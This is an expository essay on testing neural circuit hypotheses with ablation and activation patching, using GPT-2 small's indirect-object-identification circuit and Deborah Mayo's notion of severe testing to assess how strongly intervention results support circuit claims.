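# Ablation and activation patching as tests of neural circuit hypotheses

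## Transformer components, circuits and the intervention experiment

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think carries out one particular behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers test these hypotheses with interventions, in which they run the network, overwrite some of its internal values (activations) partway through, and see what happens to the output. Ablation overwrites an activation to remove the information it carries, while activation patching overwrites it with the value it takes on another input. The two overlap because ablation can also use a value from another input as the replacement.

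The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the first hints of the current approach to 2017 and 2018. They credit its wider popularity to a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig and colleagues, which scored individual parts of a language model by their causal effect on the output. The basic measurement is some score of the output on a normal run minus the same score on a run with one intermediate value overwritten. This difference is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because a wrong hypothesis can pass a weak test. A pass is stronger evidence when the test is more likely to reject a false hypothesis.

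### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely.

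Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. The running example here is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, an older, simpler kind of neural network). That makes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

What connects them is the residual stream. At each position in the text the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which starts out encoding the token and its place in the sequence. Every head and MLP block takes this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The usual shorthand is that components "read from" and "write to" the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing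 of its own. If A₁ is the summed output of the heads in the first layer and M₁ the output of that layer's MLP block, the stream after n layers is

h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ),

where h₀ is the starting vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes three smaller vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. It then averages the values using those weights, and writes a transformed version of the average into the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads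 from, and the values determine what information it gets from them. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention heads can carry information from one position to another.

The model rescales the stream's vector before passing it to each component, a step called layer normalisation. Most accounts leave this step out of their equations, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), because for a fixed input it mostly multiplies everything by one factor. But that factor depends on the whole vector, so the contributions in the sum above are only approximately independent.

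### The network as a graph

Since the stream is a running sum, the input to any component is the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written. A tenth-layer head can therefore read the output of a first-layer head as directly as that of a ninth-layer head. Elhage and colleagues quantify these connections with virtual weights, the product of the matrix with which one component writes and the matrix with which a later one reads. This product measures how much of the first component's output the second picks up. The amount may be close to zero, because the stream has enough dimensions for components to write in directions that others ignore.

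This is why researchers draw the network as a graph in which every component has a connection from every earlier one, which doesn't change what the network computes. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot receive each other's outputs, but the MLP block in that layer receives all of them. GPT-2 small has 11,611 such connections, including those from the starting vector and those to the logits, or 32,491 if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), this graph has been the standard representation since Arthur Conmy and colleagues built it into ACDC, a 2023 algorithm that searches for circuits automatically.

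In this graph, a component is a unit of the network that a researcher can intervene on, usually a head or an MLP block. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) confirm in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this is the most common choice, though other studies use single neurons or whole layers. An edge connects one component to a later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the components and edges, that its proposers say carries out a given behaviour. The rest of the network is the circuit's complement.

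Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that a subgraph cannot be run as it stands. Cutting an edge removes part of the input to the component at its far end. The experimenter has to replace the missing input with zero, an average or the value from another prompt, for example, and the choice affects the result. "The circuit's output" therefore always means the output of the full network with substitute values outside the circuit.

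### One patching experiment

The correct continuation of the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. The task of finding the indirect object is called indirect object identification (IOI).

Suppose a researcher suspects that a head H helps with this. She needs a second prompt that differs only in the information that matters, so she changes one word to get "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is now "John". The original is the clean prompt and the variant is the corrupted one. Throughout, she measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The numbers below are invented.

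1. Clean run. She feeds in the clean prompt and stores the output of every component. The logit difference is +3.0, odds of about 20 to 1 for Mary.
2. Corrupted run. She feeds in the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3.0, the same odds for John.
3. Patched run. She feeds in the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches H she replaces its output with the one she stored in the clean run. Everything after H then runs as usual on the altered stream. The logit difference comes out at −1.2.

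Patching H moved the output by 1.8 out of a possible 6.0. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports such effects as a fraction, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. H scores 0.3. The model still prefers John in the patched run, so if the researcher had recorded only its top choice, she would have concluded that H does nothing.

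The logit difference is also designed to exclude effects that raise the logits of both names equally. More generally, patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Some part of the model presumably represents that the next word should be a name, but its output is the same on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways of corrupting an IOI prompt, each of which traces different information. For instance, swapping the first two names changes the answer's position but not the answer itself.

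Researchers can also run the experiment in the other direction, by inserting corrupted outputs into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean output tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean output was necessary. Corrupting one of two heads has no effect if the other can produce the behaviour alone, and restoring only one has no effect if the behaviour requires both.

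### The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one for this task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated IOI sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 (odds of about 35 to 1). *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, still treats IOI as the canonical task.

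A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appears twice, and answering with the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does much the same, using 26 attention heads in seven classes. They write head 6 in layer 9 as 9.6, counting both layers and heads from zero.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role on the clean prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
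| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Also signal the repetition at the second "John", by attending to "and" and using the record left there |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, fetch the repetition signal and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
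| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend in the same way, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, and take over when the Name Mover Heads are gone |

"Interpretability in the Wild" found these heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary patching cannot separate a head's direct influence on a later head from its influence through other heads, because changing its output changes everything downstream. The paper therefore introduced path patching, which changes only the route between a sender and a receiver. The researchers ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"), and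 stored both sets of activations. They then reran the IOI prompt with the sender set to its value from the unrelated-names version and every other head held at its original value, and recorded what the receiver would have computed. In a last run, they gave the receiver that value and let everything after it proceed normally. The drop in logit difference measures how much that route matters. They averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts each time.

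With the logits as the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads had an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, names were passed directly through the matrices that determine what each head writes. The same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

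To find what makes the Name Mover Heads attend to Mary and not John, the researchers made those heads' queries the receiver and found the four S-Inhibition Heads. Patching all four at once shifted the Name Mover Heads' attention towards the first "John". Tracing back from the S-Inhibition Heads' values led to two Duplicate Token Heads and two Induction Heads, and tracing back from the Induction Heads' keys led to the Previous Token Heads. Another search, through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which the researchers call "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clean.

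The Backup Name Mover Heads were found by accident, during a check for missed Name Mover Heads. Ablating all three known Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads changed their outputs and made up for the loss, an effect now known as self-repair. Eight heads were included in the backup class. Four behave much like Name Mover Heads, two attend equally to both names, one mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes the cut-off for including a head as arbitrary.

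The MLP blocks are missing from the table because Wang and colleagues never intervened on them when building the circuit, and left them running throughout. They chose not to study these blocks, but the model does need them. Ablating any single MLP block other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the MLP blocks after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. Ablating the complement of the IOI circuit in the original manner therefore removes only attention heads, and the MLP blocks can still contribute to the output.

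Simple patching found only part of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time over 500 prompts, corrupting the second name as in the example above, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Mover Heads. They concluded that finding the whole circuit required both path patching and much manual inspection.

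### Three things that "circuit" can mean

When a paper announces a circuit for some task, it may be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is an importance claim, that these components matter to the behaviour. The patching experiment on H supports a claim of this kind but doesn't show what else matters. Barez and colleagues list this among the main limits of mechanistic work, since an analysis can find a real causal pathway without showing whether it is the only one.

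A subgraph claim is stronger than an importance claim. It states that the circuit can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and that the network cannot produce it without the circuit. Shi and colleagues separate this into preservation (the circuit performs as well as the full model), localisation (removing the circuit removes the ability) and minimality (no edge in the circuit is redundant). A circuit can meet one criterion and fail another. Several importance claims together do not establish a subgraph claim. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", using one head that copies "Nobel" forward a position and one neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean output in a corrupted run brings back "Prize", because the neuron is the last step and its stored output already includes the head's contribution.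 A researcher who stopped at that result would report a circuit with one part and miss the head.

Most automated methods now produce claims about subgraphs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explicitly use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models in the Pythia family, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. Even when token frequency was held fixed, 27% to 79% of the edges appeared in only one or two out of three extractions. Yet the circuits were largely interchangeable in use, and in all but the smallest model the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Since many subgraphs can each be sufficient, showing that one suffices does not justify calling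 it *the* circuit.

The strongest is a computation claim, that each part performs its hypothesised function. The right-hand column of the table above consists of such claims, and showing that a set of heads suffices does not show that any of them is correct. The best evidence in the original paper concerns the S-Inhibition Heads. Wang and colleagues thought that these heads might pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for the position of its first occurrence. They built altered sentences that changed each signal separately, took the heads' outputs on those sentences, and patched them into runs on the original prompts. The unpatched logit difference was 3.55. Scrambling the name signal reduced it to 2.45, reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, and reversing both reduced it to −3.16, close to the normal value with the opposite sign. A simple sum of the two effects,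 with position weighing more than twice as much as name, fitted all six combinations with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal also appears to be relative, since patching from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John" barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56).

Other entries have less evidence behind them. For the Duplicate Token Heads, the authors relied mainly on attention patterns, including patterns on random text, and say they lacked time to check whether the heads' weights detect repeated tokens. They also did not investigate how the Induction Heads, which were known from earlier work to help continue a repeated sequence, supply a position signal here. A role established on one set of sentences also may not hold fully for another. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and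 others in which the same IOI head kept its general role across prompt templates, but the internal signals it carried changed.

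## What makes a test of a circuit claim severe

Researchers test importance, subgraph and computation claims with the same few interventions, so a good score can look like support for any of them. How strongly the score supports a claim depends on how likely the experiment was to give a bad score if the claim were false. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls this severity and built a general account of evidence on it.

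### Fit and severity

Karl Popper held that scientists should make serious attempts to refute their theories, and even denied that they are interested in highly probable hypotheses ("Taboos of Induction and Falsification", in Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, 2018). But he said little about why surviving an attempted refutation should count in a theory's favour. Mayo started from this gap. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that if a procedure would almost certainly have revealed a particular error, and it reveals none, that is good evidence that the error is absent.

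Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give two conditions. A hypothesis H passes a severe test with some data if

1. the data agree with H, and
2. had H been false, the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with H less well.

Plenty of evidence fits a hypothesis but would probably have turned up even if the hypothesis were false. Mayo imagines a test of whether a student can recite all fifty US state capitals, in which she passes if she recites anything aloud. A student who knows the capitals will certainly pass, but so will nearly everyone else, so the test has zero severity and a pass is worthless as evidence. Most real tests fall between zero and perfect severity. Mayo compares an exam that fails 99% of the students who know less than nine-tenths of the material with an exam that fails only 40% of them.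 Passing the first is good evidence that a student knows the material. Passing the second is weaker evidence, because 60% of the students who know less than nine-tenths of the material also pass.

How severe a test is depends on its result and on the claim being tested. Mayo gives the example of a medical scan that almost never misses a disease but often raises false alarms. A clear scan is strong evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease, but an alarm is weak evidence that they do.

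Two researchers could agree on the 26 heads of the IOI circuit but disagree about what they do, with one swapping the roles that the other assigns to the Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads. If both ablate the rest of the model and measure the logit difference, they will get exactly the same number, because the calculation doesn't use the descriptions of the heads. That number may be strong evidence for the subgraph claim, but it has zero severity as a test of what each head computes.

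Mayo advises breaking large hypotheses into local ones and testing them piece by piece. This is partly a reply to the philosopher John Earman, who objected that severity demands too much. The eclipse observations of 1919 agreed with general relativity, but endlessly many other possible theories would have predicted the same bending of starlight. According to Mayo, the observers were asking narrower questions, such as whether light bends by about the predicted amount and whether gravity is responsible. Their observations could distinguish the predicted amount from other amounts. A rival theory that predicts the same deflection agrees with Einstein's on everything the observers tested. Once enough local hypotheses have passed their tests, a severe test of the larger theory may become possible.

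A severe test of a hypothesis H requires "H is false" to have a definite meaning. *Error Statistics and Learning From Error* (Mayo, 1997) gives the example of a hypothesis that some factor is responsible for at least a certain percentage of an effect. Its denial is that the factor is responsible for less. Similarly, the denial of "These heads recover at least 80% of the logit difference on these prompts, under this ablation" is that they recover less than 80%. But "This is how GPT-2 small does IOI" has no definite denial, because we can't tell how many other ways the model might do it.

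### Working it out for a circuit

Suppose an automated search returns a circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference when the rest of the model is ablated, meaning that the circuit's margin between the right and the wrong name is 87% of the full model's. The researcher claims that the circuit contains the heads the model relies on for the task. She also has 100 circuits from the same search that she knows are wrong, because each leaves out heads that the model relies on. She scores them on the same prompts with the same ablation.

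Suppose a researcher's circuit scores 87%, and she tests 100 wrong circuits for comparison. If 40 of them score 87% or more, a wrong circuit had only a 60% chance of doing worse than hers, so her result is weak evidence for her circuit. The same score is strong evidence if only one of the 100 reaches it, because that chance was then 99%.

The comparison with wrong circuits has to use the score that the tested circuit actually got. Suppose a researcher sets a pass mark of 80% and her circuit scores 87%. If 55 of the wrong circuits pass but only one reaches 87%, she would conclude from the pass mark alone that her test was weak, even though her result is strong evidence. Conversely, if a circuit barely passes a test with a good overall record, the result can be weaker evidence than that record suggests. Mayo therefore uses the pass mark to design a test and calculates severity from the result.

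To do this for a real circuit, the researcher would need to know several things she usually doesn't. She has to decide which circuits count as wrong, and that depends on her claim. A circuit that leaves out one minor head is wrong if she claims it includes every head involved, but acceptable if she claims only that it can do the task.

The researcher also has to specify what counts as repeating the experiment. Mayo notes that error probabilities can change dramatically depending on what varies between trials, and that the hypothesis itself may vary too. If the researcher fixed her circuit in advance, a repetition only needs new prompts, but if she searched for it, a repetition includes the search, along with any restarts and pruning by hand. It would then be wrong to compare her circuit with a hundred randomly chosen sets of heads. Most of those would score terribly and make 87% look remarkable,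 whereas a search that keeps whatever raises the score will produce wrong circuits that score well.

It is also hard to know which circuits are wrong, because nobody has a verified account of the mechanisms in GPT-2 small. Researchers can know the right answer if they build a small network with a mechanism they chose themselves. But the error rate they measure there applies to a real language model only if the circuit search makes similar mistakes in both.

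Finally, a sample of 100 circuits is enough to distinguish a false-pass rate near 1% from one near 40%, but not to estimate either rate precisely. If one circuit in 100 passes falsely, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to about 5%. If 40 do, it runs from about 30% to 50%.

Severity is still useful when nobody can calculate it. Mayo says that some of the strongest arguments of this kind are entirely qualitative. The S-Inhibition Head experiment provides one such argument. Reversing both hypothesised signals made the model prefer the wrong name by nearly as much as it normally prefers the right one. No one has calculated the probability of getting that result by chance, but if the heads had carried something else, there would have been no particular reason to expect such a near-complete reversal.

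### The base-rate objection

The best-known attack on Mayo's account came from the Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson. Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability before seeing the data (the prior) and update it afterwards (the posterior). In *Error Probabilities in Error*, Howson (1997) uses a simple counterexample to argue that Mayo's rule of inference is unsound.

Dethier, in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, gives a numerical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it gives the wrong result 5% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If someone picked at random tests positive, the probability that she is ill is only about 2%, because healthy people so outnumber sick people that most positive results are false alarms. Yet the hypothesis that she is ill seems to have passed a severe test, since a positive result would have been improbable if she were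 healthy.

The same arithmetic applies here. Suppose every correct circuit reaches 87%. The table shows the probability that a circuit that reaches 87% is correct, depending on how often the search finds correct circuits.

| Share of the search's circuits that are right | If 40 of 100 wrong circuits reach 87% | If 1 of 100 wrong circuits reaches 87% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 71% | 99% |

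With a search that is nearly always wrong, even the stringent test leaves the researcher at even odds.

Mayo replies that this is no counterexample. If the frequency of the disease is known and the patient was drawn at random, a statistician of her school can use that frequency too. Tests based on error probabilities are meant for the many scientific hypotheses that have no such frequency. Spanos (2010) goes further in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, arguing that the medical examples lack the basic features of a proper statistical test, including legitimate hypotheses. Dethier agrees with Mayo that the charge of unsoundness rests on a misunderstanding of classical statistics.

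A milder remaining complaint, which Dethier credits to Peter Achinstein, is that even if Mayo's rule is sound, people want a test to give them a good reason to believe the hypothesis, and for that they need a high posterior. Mayo answers that she wants to know how well a test has probed a hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is. To show why the difference matters, Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, turns the example around. In a population where 999 students in 1,000 are not ready for college, ready students always pass an admissions test, and unready ones pass 5% of the time. A student, Mary, passes. By Howson's reasoning she is still about 98% likely to be unready, and he would have judged her unready whatever her score. If she had come from a population where half the students were ready, he would have taken the same score as a sign of readiness. Mayo objects that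 this reasoning gives Mary no chance to show what she can do.

Dethier finds neither side's broader case conclusive. The critics have not argued for their assumption that the posterior is what matters, and Mayo's example is unlikely to persuade a committed Bayesian.

Severity is more useful than a base rate when a team studies one circuit in one model. The team did not draw its hypothesis at random from a population with a known share of correct ones, so any base rate would be a guess. A team that runs an automated search on thousands of behaviours and keeps whatever passes is much more like a screening clinic. It should take the base rate into account, which Mayo allows in her reply.

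### Errors that nobody listed

In the invented example, the figure of 1 in 100 covers only the kinds of wrong circuit that the researcher included, each of which left out some important head. It does not cover a circuit that scores well partly because of components outside it that she never ablated. This problem could also arise in real tests, since Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running when they ablated the complement of the IOI circuit.

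*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects that an experimenter must know all the alternative hypotheses in advance to apply Mayo's severity criterion. Alan Chalmers argued that severe testing could never warrant a theory, because a theory's content always goes beyond the evidence for it, so it could be wrong in ways that no test has checked. Mayo replies in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?* that high severity does not require infallibility.

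Her other, local answer is that an experimenter only needs to list the possible answers to the question at hand. This works well for some questions about circuits, such as "Does ablating head 9.9 lower the logit difference by more than 0.5?", which has two possible answers. But there is no such list for "What does head 9.9 compute?", so a test of a claim about what a head computes can only rule out the alternatives that someone has thought of.

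The alternatives come from mistakes that people in a field have made before and have learned to check for. Mayo calls this stock of mistakes an "error repertoire" in *Learning from Error* (1996), the opening chapter of her first book on the subject. For example, someone who infers a cause from a correlation knows to ask whether a third factor produced both. The repertoire for circuits is still new, and researchers found some of it by accident. Before they knew about self-repair, they could reasonably have ablated a head, seen no change and concluded that it did nothing. Most would now check whether later heads had made up for the loss. A test that looked severe in 2021 may therefore not look severe today.

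### Assumptions that go unstated

A researcher can at least write down the errors she knows about before she runs the test. She can also write down what she is assuming, which two authors found that interpretability papers rarely do. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow the notion of an identification assumption from econometrics. It is a condition that has to hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. They list three for activation patching:

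1. *Circuit completeness*: the components that the researcher targets account for all the causal pathways behind the behaviour. (This is an assumption about the model, and differs from completeness as a score, which compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same parts from both.)
2. *Pathway exclusivity*: the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant.
3. *Metric sufficiency*: the score reflects the causal property of interest. For IOI, this means that the logit difference is a fair measure of finding the indirect object.

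How many of these a paper needs depends on what it claims. A researcher who claims only that a head matters needs the second and third, but doesn't need to know whether other heads matter too. If she claims to have found the whole circuit, she also has to show that it is complete.

Lin and Liu read ten well-known papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders (a way of splitting activations into simpler features), causal abstraction and probing. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None tested whether its causal claim could fail, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this required, and three more did so to some extent. The other two, both about how such methods go wrong, kept the score and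 the assumptions separate.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section either. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts, venues and dates, where a section in the body of a paper would rarely show up. They would probably have recorded zero even if many of the papers had such a section, so the larger audit has almost no severity as a test of what the papers contain. It is better evidence of what the abstracts disclose, though the coders often disagreed about that. They gave the same label 57% of the time on whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions, which is only modestly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

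For the smaller audit, Lin and Liu at least searched the main texts, but they picked the papers by hand and a single coder labelled them. They say the audit cannot show how common the problem is. They also get some details wrong, such as describing Wang and colleagues as patching 10 heads for IOI, when the circuit has 26 and the search covered many more. Their evidence still supports a narrower finding, that several of the field's most influential papers do not state the assumptions explicitly.

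Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule as a remedy. Researchers should state in a paper's abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and number their assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, they should offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these disclosures could become boilerplate. Listing assumptions doesn't make a test more severe, but it helps readers see which errors the test could have caught.

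### Saying in advance what would refute the claim

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should commit to more than assumptions, by making interpretability claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For claims used to debug a model, it says falsifiability requires a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current interpretations fall short, according to the paper, because the same intervention may shift behaviour on one input but not on a similar one, or because several different features may all seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

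A criterion for failure is usually a numerical threshold, and it is often hard to decide what the threshold should be. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, faces this problem when applying Mayo's ideas to test whether an algorithm predicts what its makers intended or something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's race. Ideally, a subject expert would decide before development how much accuracy at predicting race is too much, but Coston recognises that experts often can't. Coston instead defines one specific failure, predicting race at least as well as the intended outcome, and builds a statistical test that is likely to detect it. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender, but for race the test could not establish that it was predicting the right thing. The equivalent for circuits is to ask whether 87% is higher than a wrong circuit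 would get. This is easier to answer without an arbitrary cut-off than whether 87% is high.

Fixing a threshold in advance prevents one kind of self-deception. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that a researcher whose claim misses a threshold announced beforehand cannot quietly swap that claim for a weaker one. McCann set four thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer of about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. Two covered how closely a written-out account of the model matched its outputs and its weights. The other two covered how well the account predicted the effects of patching and of ablating single components, with a correlation above 0.99 required for each. The output measure missed its threshold, at 1.74 times the permitted value, and the paper reports this.

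The other three passed, but this is almost no evidence for the account. The "account" was the trained model with some of its arithmetic rearranged and notes on what each part does, so its weights matched by construction. For the patching and ablation predictions, McCann had originally planned to use a quick estimate from gradients. Across five training runs, its correlation with the measured patching effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below the threshold of 0.99. McCann replaced it with a more careful estimate that is mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effect, apart from rounding, and the correlation rose above 0.999. The threshold stayed the same, but the new estimate was certain to meet it. McCann discloses this and warns readers not to count these passes as evidence about the mechanism. The informative version of the test, which the account could fail, used the account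 of one training run to predict the effects in others. The account did fail, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

A useful commitment therefore has to specify both a threshold and a procedure that a wrong claim could fail. For the invented circuit, the researcher might write down that its heads are enough to make the model prefer the right name, without claiming anything about what each head computes. She would commit to using 500 prompts from templates that the search never saw, and specify how she will ablate everything outside the circuit. She would give up the claim if the circuit recovers less than 80% of the logit difference, or if more than five of 100 wrong circuits from the same search do as well as hers. If the circuit then recovers 74%, the claim has failed. She can still argue that the heads matter, but she would first have to find out how often heads that don't matter reach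 74%.

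## Choosing what to ablate and what to put in its place

A researcher has to settle about six details before she can ablate everything outside a circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. A wrong circuit can pass the test much more easily under some combinations of choices than under others.

### Nodes, edges and paths

The simplest unit to overwrite is a node, the whole output of a component. Every later component then receives the changed value. Ablating an edge changes the value for only one of those components.

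A path is a complete route from the input to the output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each route through the network. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the path patching of the IOI study by giving each appearance its own label:

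f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Suppose a researcher claims that f₁ doesn't use what f₀ writes. To test this, she sets x₃ to a different prompt and leaves the other three inputs alone. If she is right, the output won't change. In a network this small, she could get the same result by ablating the edge from f₀ to f₁. In a deeper network many paths share each edge, and only path patching can change one of them without the others. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges but about 95 quadrillion paths, so testing a whole circuit path by path is often impractical.

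Path patching is more manageable when the question involves only a few components. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head A might affect the output only through a later head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching only the direct path from A to the output distinguishes the two. Wang and colleagues froze only the other heads, so the "direct" effects they measured include any that pass through MLP blocks.

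Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used paths to test the standard account of induction heads. In that account, as in the IOI circuit, an induction head uses a record left by a previous-token head to find the right position, then copies the token there. This implies that the induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head, while its queries and values come straight from the tokens. A node-level test can't represent this difference, because it either keeps or removes the previous-token head for all three.

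The researchers ran the test on a two-layer model without MLP blocks, using ordinary web text, and fed a different, randomly chosen text into every path that is unimportant under the account. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means matching the model's loss on every token, the account scored 28%. Adding paths through which other first-layer heads also pass on information about nearby tokens raised the score to 49%. The account was roughly right about which heads matter, but the induction heads used much more information than it included.

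### Token positions

A claim about a circuit may also specify the token position at which each head matters. The example prompt about John and Mary has 14 tokens, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small produce 2,016 outputs on it, one per head at each position. Keeping the 26 heads of the IOI circuit at every position preserves 364 of these outputs. But the published description gives each head one position, such as the second "John" or the end of the prompt, and keeping each head only at its own position preserves 26 outputs.

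Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim. If a researcher specifies positions, she should ablate the circuit's own heads at all other positions, and if she specifies edges, she should ablate edges. Wang and colleagues ablated their circuit's heads at the other positions, but they ablated nodes rather than edges, even though they described the circuit in terms of edges.

### Damaging a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

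Noising means inserting corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising means inserting clean values into a corrupted run. Researchers can do either to the circuit or to the rest of the model, which gives four tests.

| Starting run | Overwrite | Prediction of the circuit claim | What success supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour breaks | The circuit is necessary |
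| Clean | The complement, with corrupted values | The behaviour survives | The circuit is sufficient when it has to compute its own outputs |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns | The circuit's stored clean outputs are sufficient |
| Corrupted | The complement, with clean values | The behaviour stays broken | The circuit is necessary, because the rest can't manage without it |

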